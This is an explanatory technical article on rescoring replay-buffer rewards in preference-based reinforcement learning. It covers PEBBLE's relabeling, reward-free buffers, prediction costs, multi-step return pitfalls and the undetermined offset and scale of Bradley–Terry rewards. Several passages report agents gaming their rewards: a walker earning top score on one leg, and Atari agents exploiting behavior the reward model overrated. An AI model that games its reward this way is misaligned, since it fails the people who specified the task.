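# Relabeling the replay buffer when a learned reward model changes in preference-based reinforcement learning

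## What is preference-based reinforcement learning, and why do its rewards change during training?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good rule for computing the reward. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rule with one learned from human judgments. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behavior and marks the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict rewards that agree with those judgments, and the agent trains on the predictions.

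In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups working independently in 2011, and classify it as one branch of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also includes the fine-tuning of language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled it up to deep neural networks and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots.

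The example here is one of those robots, a simulated jointed walker that has to learn to walk to the right. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to favor the clip in which the walker's center moved to the right, and to break near-ties by how high the center was. Human comparisons can help avoid unwanted behavior that a hand-written reward allows. In *PEBBLE*, which introduced the training method of that name, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a similar walker on its benchmark's hand-written reward, and it earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they trained it on 200 comparisons from a human instead, it walked on both legs.

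### States, actions and value

At each time step, the simulator gives the agent a state, which for the walker is a list of quantities such as joint positions and velocities. The agent then chooses an action, which is a set of commands to the joints. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions. A transition is the record of one step, made up of the state s, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r.

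The agent's aim is to maximize the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues set it to 0.99 for their walker, so a reward 100 steps in the future is multiplied by about 0.37, and a walker that received a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a return of 100.

Most of that return lies in the future, so the agent needs an estimate of it. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The network that learns this quantity is the critic. (The policy network is, correspondingly, the actor.) Nobody can wait for an endless future in order to check the critic's guess, so the training procedure builds a substitute answer, the Bellman target, out of a single transition:

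r + γQ(s′,a′)

Here a′ is an action that the policy would take in the next state. Suppose the walker receives a reward of 0.8 and the critic's value estimate for the next state and action is 60. The target is then 0.8 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.2, and a training step moves Q(s,a) a little toward 60.2.

The critic's own estimate contributed 59.4 to that target, and the reward contributed only 0.8. If the reward had been 0.3, the target would have been 59.7. Training a network's estimate toward a target that contains another of its estimates is called bootstrapping, and most of what a critic learns spreads this way. Each reward first changes the estimate at its own transition, and repeated updates then carry the effect back to the states that lead there.

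A network trained on targets computed from its own output can easily become unstable. The usual remedy is a target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies the next-state estimate. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) computes the copy as an exponential moving average of the critic's weights. In the PEBBLE settings, the copy moves 0.5% of the way toward the critic's current weights at every second update, so replacing half of its earlier contents takes around 280 updates.

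### Reusing old experience

An on-policy algorithm trains only on fresh transitions from the current policy, then discards them. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from transitions generated by earlier policies. It stores transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. The standard buffer is equally likely to select any transition, and *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this implicitly treats them all as equally useful. While both are in the buffer, a step from the walker's first minutes of flailing is as likely to be drawn as a step from its latest attempt.

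The off-policy algorithm behind PEBBLE is soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced. It alternates between two losses. The critic loss, averaged over transitions from the buffer, is

( Q(s,a) − r − γV̄(s′) )²

where V̄(s′) is the average, over actions a′ that the current policy would take, of Q̄(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′). Q̄ is the target network and π(a′|s′) is the probability that the policy gives to a′. The logarithm term is a bonus for randomness, which encourages exploration, and the temperature α sets its size. Apart from that bonus, this is the squared distance between the critic's estimate and the Bellman target.

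The actor loss, averaged over states from the buffer and actions from the current policy, is

α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a)

Minimizing it shifts the policy toward actions that the critic rates highly, while keeping some randomness.

The actor loss contains no reward term, so whatever the reward model has learned about good walking reaches the policy only through the critic. Three of the four items in a stored transition are facts about the simulator: the walker was in state s, took action a, and ended up in state s′. These stay true however the task changes. But the reward r, when it comes from a learned model, records what that model predicted at the time.

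### From comparisons to a reward

A rater compares segments, which are runs of consecutive states and actions, rather than scoring single steps. Segments were 50 steps long in the PEBBLE walker experiments. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, they were one or two seconds of video, and raters took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query. The rater prefers one segment, calls a tie, or says the two can't be compared, in which case the pair is dropped from the data. In most published experiments, a script replaces the rater and picks the segment with the higher true reward. This makes experiments fast and scores exact, but it is somewhat less realistic. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with scripted raters that can also make mistakes, skip queries or give too much weight to the end of a segment, and found that existing methods often performed poorly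 when raters gave wrong labels.

To learn from such labels, the reward model has to turn rewards into predictions about choices. It does so with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring scores from paired comparisons. Let R_A and R_B be the sums of predicted rewards over segments A and B. The predicted probability that the rater prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R_A) / ( exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) )

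Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss. When the rater prefers one segment, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that segment. When the rater judges a tie, it is the average of the losses for the two possible choices.

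A rater compares two clips of the walker. In A it lurches to the right and ends up off balance, and in B it takes one clean step. The current reward model predicts a total of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, so it gives A a probability of e²/(e² + e) ≈ 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the rater picks A and −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if the rater picks B. If the rater picks B, training changes the network's weights to lower the rewards in A and raise those in B. After some updates the totals might be 1.2 and 1.9, which gives B a probability of about 0.67 and reduces the loss to 0.40. These updates change the predicted rewards for the steps in both clips and, to some degree, for every other state the walker has visited, because one set of weights produces them all.

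The loss depends only on the difference between the two totals, so adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the probabilities for two segments of equal length. Comparisons therefore leave the overall level of the reward undetermined, and implementers have to set it another way. Christiano and colleagues normalized the predicted rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation. Lee and colleagues passed the output through a tanh function, which limits it to between −1 and 1. Both groups used an ensemble of reward networks, with three networks in most experiments. *PrefO2O* (2026) still fits its reward model with Bradley–Terry probabilities and the cross-entropy loss.

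Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a reward model is judged during fitting by how well it ranks clips, but the agent then tries to maximize the model's output. A model that ranks clips well can still lead to a poor policy.

### The loop, and the reward that moves inside it

Training repeats a cycle. The agent acts and collects experience, and the algorithm selects pairs of segments from that experience for the rater to compare. The algorithm then refits the reward model on all the comparisons so far, and the agent continues training under the new rewards. Each round of collecting preferences and refitting the reward model is called a feedback session. In the largest-budget PEBBLE run on the walker, a session took place every 20,000 time steps (roughly 20 episodes) and collected 140 of the 1,400 total comparisons. The run therefore had ten sessions, each of which produced a new reward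 function.

Christiano and colleagues ran the three processes at the same time, without separate sessions, so the reward changed more or less continuously. They collected a quarter of the robot comparisons from a randomly initialized policy at the start, then gradually reduced the labeling rate, which reached half its initial value after two million frames.

The reward for the same step could change from one feedback session to the next. At the first session, the walker mostly falls over, so the rater compares bad falls with less bad ones. A reward model fitted to these comparisons may well learn to reward an upright torso, but it has no examples of anything like a stride. The agent optimizes this reward and learns to stand still. At the next session, the rater sees one walker standing and another shuffling forward, and picks the one shuffling. After the refit, the reward model gives standing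 still a lower reward than before, even though the stored steps are the same.

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons first and fitting the reward model once, as an ablation, and got poor results. The early clips cover only the states that an early policy visits, so the reward model captures only part of the task, and maximizing its reward can produce very strange behavior. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. A fixed reward model is more workable in the offline setting, where the training data are also fixed. *PrefMoE* (2026), for instance, fits the reward model in its experiments to a fixed set of human preferences, scores the whole dataset once, and leaves the model unchanged while the policy trains. An agent that explores as it learns keeps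 reaching states that no rater has judged, so it needs new comparisons and an updated reward model.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the critic's Bellman targets change as the critic and the policy improve, but the reward function stays fixed. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of actions, if the policy and the reward are fixed, repeated Bellman updates converge to the policy's true (soft) Q-function from any starting point. In preference-based reinforcement learning, each refit of the reward model also changes this Q-function before the critic has converged to it.

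### Why the 2017 work trained on-policy

Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because the reward "may be non-stationary" and others had already applied these methods successfully to such problems. They used trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robotics tasks and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari. Both are on-policy. The current reward model scores each fresh batch, and the algorithm trains the policy on that batch and then discards it, so outdated rewards can't mislead later training. The general training loop that Lee and colleagues give in B-Pref includes a line that empties the buffer whenever the algorithm is on-policy.

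This protects the data but not the networks, which carry over from one reward function to the next. There is a hint of this in the 2017 experiments, where Christiano and colleagues changed only one setting from its usual value, TRPO's bonus for randomness. To explore adequately, TRPO relies on its limit on how far the policy can move in one update, and they warned that exploration can fall short when the reward is changing.

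On-policy methods need a lot of experience. Haarnoja and colleagues note that these methods require new samples for each gradient step, and that even relatively simple tasks can take millions of steps of data collection. The Atari agents of 2017 trained for 50 million time steps each, which was manageable in a simulator. Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost of an Atari run at about $25, compared with about $36 for the five hours of human labor needed for 5,000 labels, and their main concern was to save labels. Collecting 50 million steps on a physical robot would be much harder.

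Lee and colleagues argued in 2021 that on-policy training wastes labels as well as samples. They rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm, PPO, and gave it 2,100 comparisons on the walker and two other locomotion tasks. It failed to match PPO trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, with 1,400 comparisons, did match soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. That comparison mixes several changes, since PEBBLE also adds an unsupervised exploration phase and selects queries differently. The test in B-Pref is fairer because it gave both methods the exploration phase and the same query selection, and PEBBLE still did better in most environments. But PPO and soft actor-critic differ in more than their use of old data, so the size of the gap does not show exactly how much on-policy training hurts performance.

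Off-policy training brings back the problem that the 2017 design had avoided. The replay buffer stores the walker's past transitions with rewards predicted by past reward models. Lee and colleagues observe that soft actor-critic performs poorly when the reward changes because it reuses old experience, which is also what makes it efficient. They therefore rescored every stored transition with the newest reward model after each refit, and many later methods do the same. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2026) takes its preferences from a language model and trains a different off-policy algorithm, DQN, but still relabels its whole buffer at every reward update.

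## How does relabeling work, step by step?

PEBBLE begins without any human judgments. For the first 10,000 time steps the agent trains on an intrinsic reward, which the program computes from the agent's own experience without reference to the task. Lee and colleagues chose a measure of novelty:

r_int(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here s_k is the k-th nearest neighbor of the state s among all the states in the replay buffer. If the walker gets into a posture unlike any it has been in before, the distance is large and so is the reward. Soft actor-critic trains on these rewards as it would on any others, and the walker learns to move in a variety of ways. Lee and colleagues added this phase mainly to help the rater, because a random policy visits few states and its clips are hard to judge.

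The phase produces a policy that can explore and a buffer of 10,000 transitions. In the published algorithm, each transition's reward field contains a novelty score.

### One feedback session

Next, in the first feedback session, PEBBLE draws a large batch of segment pairs from the buffer and keeps those for which the reward model's predicted preference is closest to 50–50. (Lee and colleagues also tried choosing pairs at random or by how much the ensemble's three networks disagreed.) After the rater compares the segments in each selected pair, PEBBLE refits the reward model. It initializes the reward model's weights only at the start of the run, so each refit starts from the current weights.

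Then PEBBLE relabels. It runs the refitted reward model on the state and action in every stored transition, and writes the prediction over the stored reward:

(s, a, s′, r_old) → (s, a, s′, r̂(s,a))

Relabeling changes only r and leaves s, a and s′ as they were. Soft actor-critic then resumes. Each new transition enters the buffer with a reward from the current model, so until the next session every reward in the buffer comes from the same network with the same weights.

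For example, a transition from the exploration phase in which the walker stands upright might enter the buffer with a novelty score of 1.4. At the first session, the rater prefers upright clips to falls, and relabeling changes the 1.4 to 0.6. At the second session, the rater prefers shuffling forward to standing, and relabeling changes the 0.6 to 0.1. If the target network's estimate for the next state is 60 at that moment, the Bellman target for this transition drops from 60.0 to 59.5 (leaving out the bonus for randomness). The remaining 59.4 comes from the critic's estimate, which doesn't change immediately because relabeling changes the buffer but not the weights of the critic, the target network or the policy.

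The first relabeling is the most drastic, because it replaces a reward for novelty with a reward for the task. It turns the 10,000 exploration steps into ordinary training data for walking. Otherwise, those steps would keep their rewards for odd postures, and they would still make up a third of the buffer at the second session, 20,000 steps later. Lee and colleagues gave the same exploration phase to PPO, their on-policy baseline. PPO improved on two of the three locomotion tasks, but it could not reuse the exploration data in this way.

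### How many times the buffer changes

Lee and colleagues gave the walker ten sessions whether the budget was 1,400, 700 or 400 comparisons. Each session had 140, 70 or 40 comparisons respectively, and the interval between sessions stayed the same. They used the same settings for the Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For the four-legged Quadruped, they halved the size of the sessions and so doubled their number. A smaller budget therefore gave each reward model less evidence but did not reduce the number of times the reward changed.

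Sessions were much more frequent on Meta-world, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or pressing a button. The rater compared 64 pairs every 2,400 steps, or 128 pairs every 4,800 steps on the two tasks that allowed the most comparisons. Collecting 10,000 comparisons takes about 156 sessions of 64 pairs, and collecting 50,000 takes about 390 sessions of 128. The same method can therefore produce ten reward functions in one run and several hundred in another.

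The reward model stops changing once the query budget is used up. If the walker's first session comes right after exploration, this happens with the tenth session, at step 190,000. From then on, the agent does ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model, although its networks were trained under earlier rewards. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) says that methods that learn a reward usually make most of their queries early, then spend the rest of training optimizing the policy against the learned reward.

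### Storing no reward at all

Three years before PEBBLE, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI (2018) avoided stale labels by not storing rewards. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, they trained game-playing agents on comparisons and recordings of a human expert. They used a variant of DQN, an off-policy algorithm that learns a critic and usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it needs no separate policy network. Each stored transition contains an observation, an action, a discount factor and the next observation, but no reward. Whenever the algorithm draws a batch for training, it computes the rewards with the current reward model.

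Storing transitions without rewards is convenient because of the expert recordings. The buffer holds up to a million of the agent's own transitions and discards the oldest first, but it keeps the expert's transitions for the whole run, which lasts 50 million steps and includes 500 rounds of reward training. The agent starts training on the expert's transitions before anyone has compared any clips, when the reward model outputs small random values. Those values don't have to be removed later because the buffer never stored them.

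The scores suggest that off-policy learning from a changing reward could work in 2018, though it wasn't better than the on-policy alternative on every game. Without the expert recordings, Ibarz and colleagues' agents averaged about 1,600 points on Enduro, where Christiano and colleagues' method had scored 0. On Beamrider, Ibarz and colleagues' agents scored 3,000, while Christiano and colleagues' method had scored 10,000. The algorithms and the number of labels also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the replay buffer.

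The open-source library imitation implements the same design with a wrapper around an ordinary replay buffer. According to imitation's *Developer Guide*, the wrapper returns transitions "with rewards specified by a reward function". A second wrapper, around the simulator, replaces the reward at each step as the agent acts, which fixes the label at the time of collection. An off-policy agent with only the simulator wrapper would train on stale labels after the first refit. In imitation's source code, the setup function adds the buffer wrapper to an off-policy algorithm only if the caller passes in a reward function for relabeling, so the wrapper is easy to leave out.

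### When the two designs agree

If the reward model changes only at feedback sessions, the critic gets the same labels whether the algorithm rewrites the buffer after each session or computes rewards when it samples a batch. Let r̂ₖ be the reward model after session k, and consider a batch drawn between sessions k and k+1. If the algorithm rewrites the buffer, transitions already stored at session k have the reward r̂ₖ(s,a) because they were relabeled then, and newer transitions have it because r̂ₖ was the current model when they arrived. If the algorithm computes rewards on sampling, it uses r̂ₖ for every transition in the batch. The critic's targets are therefore identical, and with the same random numbers the whole run would be too, apart from rounding.

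Ibarz and colleagues kept the reward model fixed within each iteration of 100,000 steps, so rewriting the buffer after each iteration would have produced the same training rewards as computing them on sampling. The choice between the two was a matter of engineering. It would matter more in the setup of Christiano and colleagues, who trained the reward model alongside the agent, because stored labels would start to go out of date as soon as they were written. Only computing rewards on sampling would keep them current. Changing the normalization of the model's output also makes stored labels out of date, just as changing its weights does.

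The equivalence also requires the model to produce the same output each time it receives the same input. Ibarz and colleagues trained their reward model with noise on its inputs and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. Both help during training, but if they stayed on during labeling, rewriting would store one randomly varying reward for each transition, while computing on sampling would give the transition a slightly different reward every time. The reward networks in the imitation library have separate methods for training and evaluation.

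Neither design updates anything else that the buffer may store. For example, Ibarz and colleagues based each transition's replay priority on the critic's error when the algorithm last sampled it, so the priority depended on an earlier reward.

### The cost of each design

The easiest way to compare the computation each method needs is to count reward predictions between refits. Computing rewards when transitions are sampled takes B × G predictions, where B is the batch size and G is the number of gradient steps between refits. If the buffer holds N transitions, rewriting their stored rewards takes N predictions, plus one for each new transition.

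In the PEBBLE walker runs, B is 1,024. With one gradient step per time step, which is common for soft actor-critic, G is 20,000. Computing rewards on sampling then takes about 20.5 million predictions per session, while rewriting a buffer of a million transitions takes 1 million. The actual gap is wider because the walker's buffer is much smaller than that during the sessions. It grows from 10,000 transitions at the first session to 190,000 at the tenth, so all ten rewrites together take about 1 million predictions. Computing on sampling would take about 205 million over the ten intervals that follow the sessions. It would also keep making 1,024 predictions per gradient step for the rest of training, even though the reward model no longer changed.

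Rewriting the buffer and computing rewards on sampling take the same number of predictions when batch size times gradient steps between refits equals buffer size (B × G = N). At that point, the algorithm draws each stored transition once on average before the next refit. If it draws them more often, rewriting takes fewer predictions because it reuses the stored rewards. If it draws them less often, rewriting takes more, and the next refit replaces many of the rewards before they are used. With batches of 1,024 and a buffer of a million transitions, the two methods are equal at about 977 gradient steps between refits. With a refit every 100 steps, computing on sampling would take 102,400 predictions per refit, while rewriting would take a million.

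| Setup | Batch size | Gradient steps between refits | Predictions, computing on sampling | Predictions, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, walker | 1,024 | 20,000 | 20.5 million | 190,000 at the last session |
| Lee and colleagues, Meta-world with 10,000 comparisons | 512 | 2,400 | 1.2 million | about 380,000 at the last session |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | 32 | 25,000 | 0.8 to 2.4 million | 1 million with a full buffer |

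The Atari setup is close to break-even. It uses small batches and makes one update every four steps, which comes to 800,000 draws per iteration. The table gives a range because Ibarz and colleagues mixed one-step and three-step targets, and a three-step target needs three rewards.

The choice often matters less than one would expect from these counts. Running the reward model on every batch would slow PEBBLE down somewhat, but probably not by much, because the reward model is much smaller than the critic. It consists of three networks, each with three layers of 256 units, while the critic on the walker has layers of 1,024 units. A connection between two layers of 1,024 units has about a million weights, compared with 65,000 for two layers of 256. Each training step also computes gradients for the critic, which labeling does not require.

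Some reward models take images as input. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which gets its preferences from a vision-language model (a network that processes both images and text), stores a rendered image with every transition. It also fixes the buffer's capacity, partly to limit the computation needed to process rewards.

Rewriting stored rewards also leaves more room for mistakes. A replay buffer is usually a fixed-size array, and once it is full, new transitions replace old ones starting from the first slot. A loop that relabels from the first slot up to the current write position covers every transition while the buffer is filling. Once writing wraps around, the same loop skips the transitions from that position onward, leaving their old rewards in place. The program gives no error, and the agent may still learn tolerably well.

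### Rewards that can't be rescored

Rescoring works only if the buffer contains everything the reward model takes as input. For the walker, that means a state and an action, which every transition includes. A common way of speeding up value learning breaks this condition.

Where the Bellman target uses one reward, a multi-step return uses several before it turns to the critic's estimate. With three steps, the target is

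r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(s₃,a₃)

which carries reward information back three steps in a single update. To save memory and computation, an implementer can add up the three rewards as they arrive and store one compressed transition, made up of s₀, a₀, the sum and s₃. This is harmless if the reward function never changes. If the reward function is a learned model, it is a mistake, because the sum depends on three state–action pairs and the compressed transition contains only the first. After a refit, there is no way to work out what the sum should now be.

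Leaving the old sum in place makes it a permanent stale label. Running the usual relabeling loop does something worse. The loop writes the single reward r̂(s₀,a₀) over a sum of three, while the critic's loss continues to discount the next value by γ³. Suppose the current model gives the walker a reward of 1 at every step, so that the correct value is 100. With the damaged targets, the critic settles where

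V = 1 + γ³V

With γ = 0.99, this gives V ≈ 33.7, about a third of the correct value. In a real task, the error affects which action looks best, because the target omits two of every three rewards, and those rewards differ between actions. It would not have this effect if every state had the same reward.

The remedy is to store single steps in order and sum their rewards after sampling. Ibarz and colleagues computed every reward after sampling, so they could use three-step returns with an up-to-date reward model. An implementer who rewrites the buffer instead can sum the rewritten single-step rewards after sampling.

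Some reward models need a longer history. *PrefO2O* computes the reward at each step from a sliding window of the last H state–action pairs, where H is the length of the segments in its offline training data. Rescoring a transition therefore requires the H − 1 pairs before it, in order. A buffer that stores transitions in isolation doesn't keep this history, and when a full buffer discards its oldest entries, the transitions just after them lose part of their windows.

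A reward can also have more than one part that goes out of date. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes RUNE, a 2022 method by Liang and colleagues that gives the agent a bonus for states on which the reward networks disagree. Refitting those networks changes both the predicted reward and the bonus. If an implementer stored the sum of the two and updated only the predicted reward, the label would still include the old bonus.

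### Other things called relabeling

Hindsight relabeling, the best-known technique with a similar name, does nearly the opposite, keeping the reward function fixed and changing the goal. It applies to agents that receive a goal, such as a position for a robot's hand to reach. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard reward, which is 1 if the next state is close enough to the goal g and 0 otherwise. An agent that misses its goal gets a reward of 0 and learns little. Hindsight relabeling therefore stores a second copy of the transition with a new goal g′, a state the agent reached later in the same episode, so that the episode counts as a success under the new goal.

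Hindsight relabeling changes the goal, which is one input to a fixed reward function, while PEBBLE changes the reward function and keeps the inputs fixed. Hindsight relabeling also keeps the original transition alongside the altered copy, because each has the correct reward for its own goal. PEBBLE overwrites the old reward because the agent no longer needs it.

The word "preference" adds to the confusion because in multi-objective reinforcement learning it often means a list of weights, such as 70% speed and 30% energy saving, that the agent receives as an input. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the stored weights with weights that match what the agent achieved, or with random ones close to the originals, but doesn't change the rewards. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective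 Reinforcement Learning* tested replacement with weights that match what the agent achieved. It found that this made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and environment, because the critic trained on a narrow range of weights. That finding isn't evidence against rescoring a buffer with a newer reward model, which doesn't involve these weights.

Offline methods use "relabeling" in a sense closer to PEBBLE's. In *PrefMoE*, "reward relabeling" means scoring the dataset once. The operation on the data is the same as in PEBBLE, but the critic trains on only one version of the reward.

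### Relabeling in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still relabels the whole buffer in much the same way as in 2021. *PRIMT* (2025), which takes its feedback from large pretrained models, builds all the methods it compares on PEBBLE and relabels every reward in the buffer whenever it learns a new reward model. Its segments are 100 steps long, and feedback arrives every 5,000 steps, four times as often as in PEBBLE's walker task. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* used PEBBLE itself as a baseline on five Meta-world tasks, running the official code from B-Pref with the published settings and random seeds.

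*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) uses relabeling outside robotics. Its agent controls the traffic lights at a simulated four-way intersection, and a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, replaces the rater. It reads text descriptions of two stretches of traffic and chooses the one that better fits the user's instructions, for example to cut emissions without delaying many more cars. The reward model is again an ensemble of three networks.

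The start of training resembles PEBBLE's exploration phase. Zhao and colleagues first fill a small buffer by training the agent on an arbitrary stand-in reward, then ask for preferences on that experience and fit the first reward model. After that, they collect feedback every 5,000 steps and train with batches of 128. At one gradient step per environment step, computing rewards each time a batch is sampled would take 640,000 predictions between updates. Rewriting the stored rewards once per update would take fewer predictions unless the buffer held at least 640,000 transitions.

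## How much does the reward change from one update to the next?

After a refit, the stored reward for the same step can change for three reasons. New comparisons may contain information that the earlier ones lacked. The refit may arrive at different weights partly by chance. And some properties of the reward, such as its overall level, can change without affecting how well the model fits the comparisons.

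A large change in the reward can be a correction the agent needs. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw an Atari agent's game score drop for a while as its predicted reward rose, because the agent had found behavior that the reward model overrated. Once such behavior shows up often in the agent's clips, the annotator can mark it as worse, and the next refit lowers its reward. This correction also makes the critic's estimates for the behavior wrong all at once.

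The rewards change partly by chance, because each refit uses random batches of comparisons for a limited number of training steps. A second refit on the same data would give slightly different rewards, especially for environment steps unlike any in the compared clips. In the schedule that Ibarz and colleagues used, the labeling rate falls during the run, and by their formula the last iterations bring only about five new labels each. After each iteration, though, the reward model trains on 6,250 batches of 16 pairs, or 100,000 draws from about 6,800 labels, most of which have already been drawn more than a thousand times. Five labels can matter if they expose a new loophole, but much of the change in those late updates probably comes from refitting.

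### The undetermined offset

A constant c added to the reward at every step cancels when the model compares two segments of equal length. The values do change, because the agent expects to receive the constant at every future step:

Q_new(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c + γc + γ²c + … = Q(s,a) + c/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, adding a constant c to every reward shifts the value of every state by 100c. Two reward models can therefore agree on every preference and differ by only 0.05 per step, yet give values that are 5 apart in every state.

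Training on more comparisons of equal-length clips doesn't correct a constant shift in the reward. For any pair, the gradients of the loss with respect to R_A and R_B are equal and opposite, so if the reward network has a linear output, their effects on the output bias cancel exactly. The offset can still move as a side effect of changes to the other weights.

Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change which policy is best if every episode has the same length, because every policy's return changes by the same amount. In the PEBBLE walker task, an episode lasts about 1,000 steps whether the walker strides or lies on the floor. The same holds with soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness, since a constant common to all actions cancels when the policy turns values into probabilities. The critic still has to shift all its estimates by 100c, which it does gradually.

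### When episodes can end early

Suppose instead that the simulator ends the episode when the walker falls. Different policies now receive the constant a different number of times. Compare a walker that stands still indefinitely with one that lunges forward for ten steps and then falls:

| Behavior | Reward per step | Value | Reward per step minus 0.4 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still indefinitely | 0.2 | 20 | −0.2 | −20 |
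| Lunge for 10 steps, then fall | 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.96 |

Under both sets of rewards, a ten-step clip of lunging scores 3 points higher than a ten-step clip of standing, and the model gives the lunge a 0.95 probability of being preferred. But standing is the better policy under the original rewards, and lunging is better after the subtraction. Lunging becomes the better policy once the subtracted constant exceeds about 0.17. An offset that drifts between sessions could therefore change which behavior the agent should learn without changing the predicted preferences.

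Comparing clips of different lengths would help to determine the offset, because adding c to every step's reward would change the difference between the totals by c(n_A − n_B). Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* that fixed-length segments aren't strictly necessary, and that they do harm when a scripted rater judges a task whose true reward is a constant penalty per step. The penalty encourages the agent to finish quickly, but any two 50-step clips have the same total, so the rater calls every pair a tie and the reward model never learns the penalty.

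Christiano and colleagues avoided early endings, though for a different reason. Ending an episode when the robot falls reveals that falling is bad, and they wanted the agent to learn the task from comparisons alone, so they replaced the endings with penalties that the agent had to learn.

Ibarz and colleagues also hid the ends of games, so in Seaquest, where the player's submarine has to surface for air, their agent never learned to surface. The extra time it could spend shooting enemies outweighed the small penalty for a lost game. It scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the game's own score. They also attributed the low score to the comparisons, which didn't capture how many more points the game gives for bringing a full load of divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

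### The undetermined scale

A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues give the example of a clip worth 10 points, which gets the same label when it loses to a clip worth 11 as when it loses to a clip worth 100. The reward model can learn the size of the difference only indirectly, from comparisons with clips that fall in between. A refit could therefore widen the reward gap between walking and standing, narrow the one between standing and falling, and still agree with every label.

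The size of the whole reward function is a particular problem when labels contain no mistakes, as with a perfect scripted rater. Suppose the model already ranks every pair correctly. For a pair whose totals differ by d, multiplying all rewards by k gives a loss of

ln(1 + e^(−kd))

With d = 1, the loss is 0.31 at k = 1, 0.13 at k = 2 and 0.007 at k = 5. The loss keeps falling as k grows, so no finite scale minimizes it, and training continues to push the rewards apart. PEBBLE starts each refit from the current weights, so the growth in scale can carry over from one session to the next. Ties counteract this growth, because the loss for a tie is lowest when the two totals are equal.

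Rater mistakes also limit the scale of the rewards. If a rater picks the worse clip in 5% of similar comparisons, the best fit gives the better clip a probability P of 0.95, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.9 between the clips' total rewards. But Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, so they fitted 0.9P + 0.05 to the labels instead of P. With that adjustment, the best fit to the same 5% error rate is P = 1, which requires an infinite difference. The adjustment keeps a few wrong labels from distorting the rewards, but it also removes this limit on their scale.

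Scale matters in soft actor-critic because the algorithm weighs reward against randomness. For given values, the policy that minimizes the actor loss is

π(a|s) ∝ exp( Q(s,a)/α )

Multiplying every reward by 3 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the temperature α by 3. Suppose the walker has two possible actions whose values differ by 0.1, and α is 0.1. The policy chooses the better action 73% of the time. If the difference in value triples and α stays the same, the policy chooses the better action 95% of the time and explores much less, although the rater's preferences haven't changed.

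In practice, α usually adapts during training. Lee and colleagues start it at 0.1, and the soft actor-critic implementation they used then adjusts it to keep the policy's randomness near a target. This corrects for a gradual change in the reward's scale, but after a sudden change the policy may be too random or not random enough until α adjusts.

Algorithms without a temperature are sensitive to reward scale too. Ibarz and colleagues train their agent with an extra loss that pushes the value of the expert's action at least 1 above that of any other action. This margin is fixed, so it matters less when rewards are larger. They hoped that a critic that predicts a distribution of returns would be less sensitive to scale, but they couldn't get it to train stably.

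### Normalization, bounds and ensembles

Ibarz and colleagues fix both the offset and the scale by normalizing the reward model's output every 100,000 agent steps:

r_norm = 0.05 × (r − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted rewards over the clips that the annotator has compared. If a refit multiplies every reward by k and adds c, μ and σ change to match, so r_norm stays the same. They chose the standard deviation of 0.05 by experiment and called it important for stable training. Christiano and colleagues also used 0.05 for Atari but used 1 for the robots, and noted that they could have adjusted the learning rates and the entropy bonus instead.

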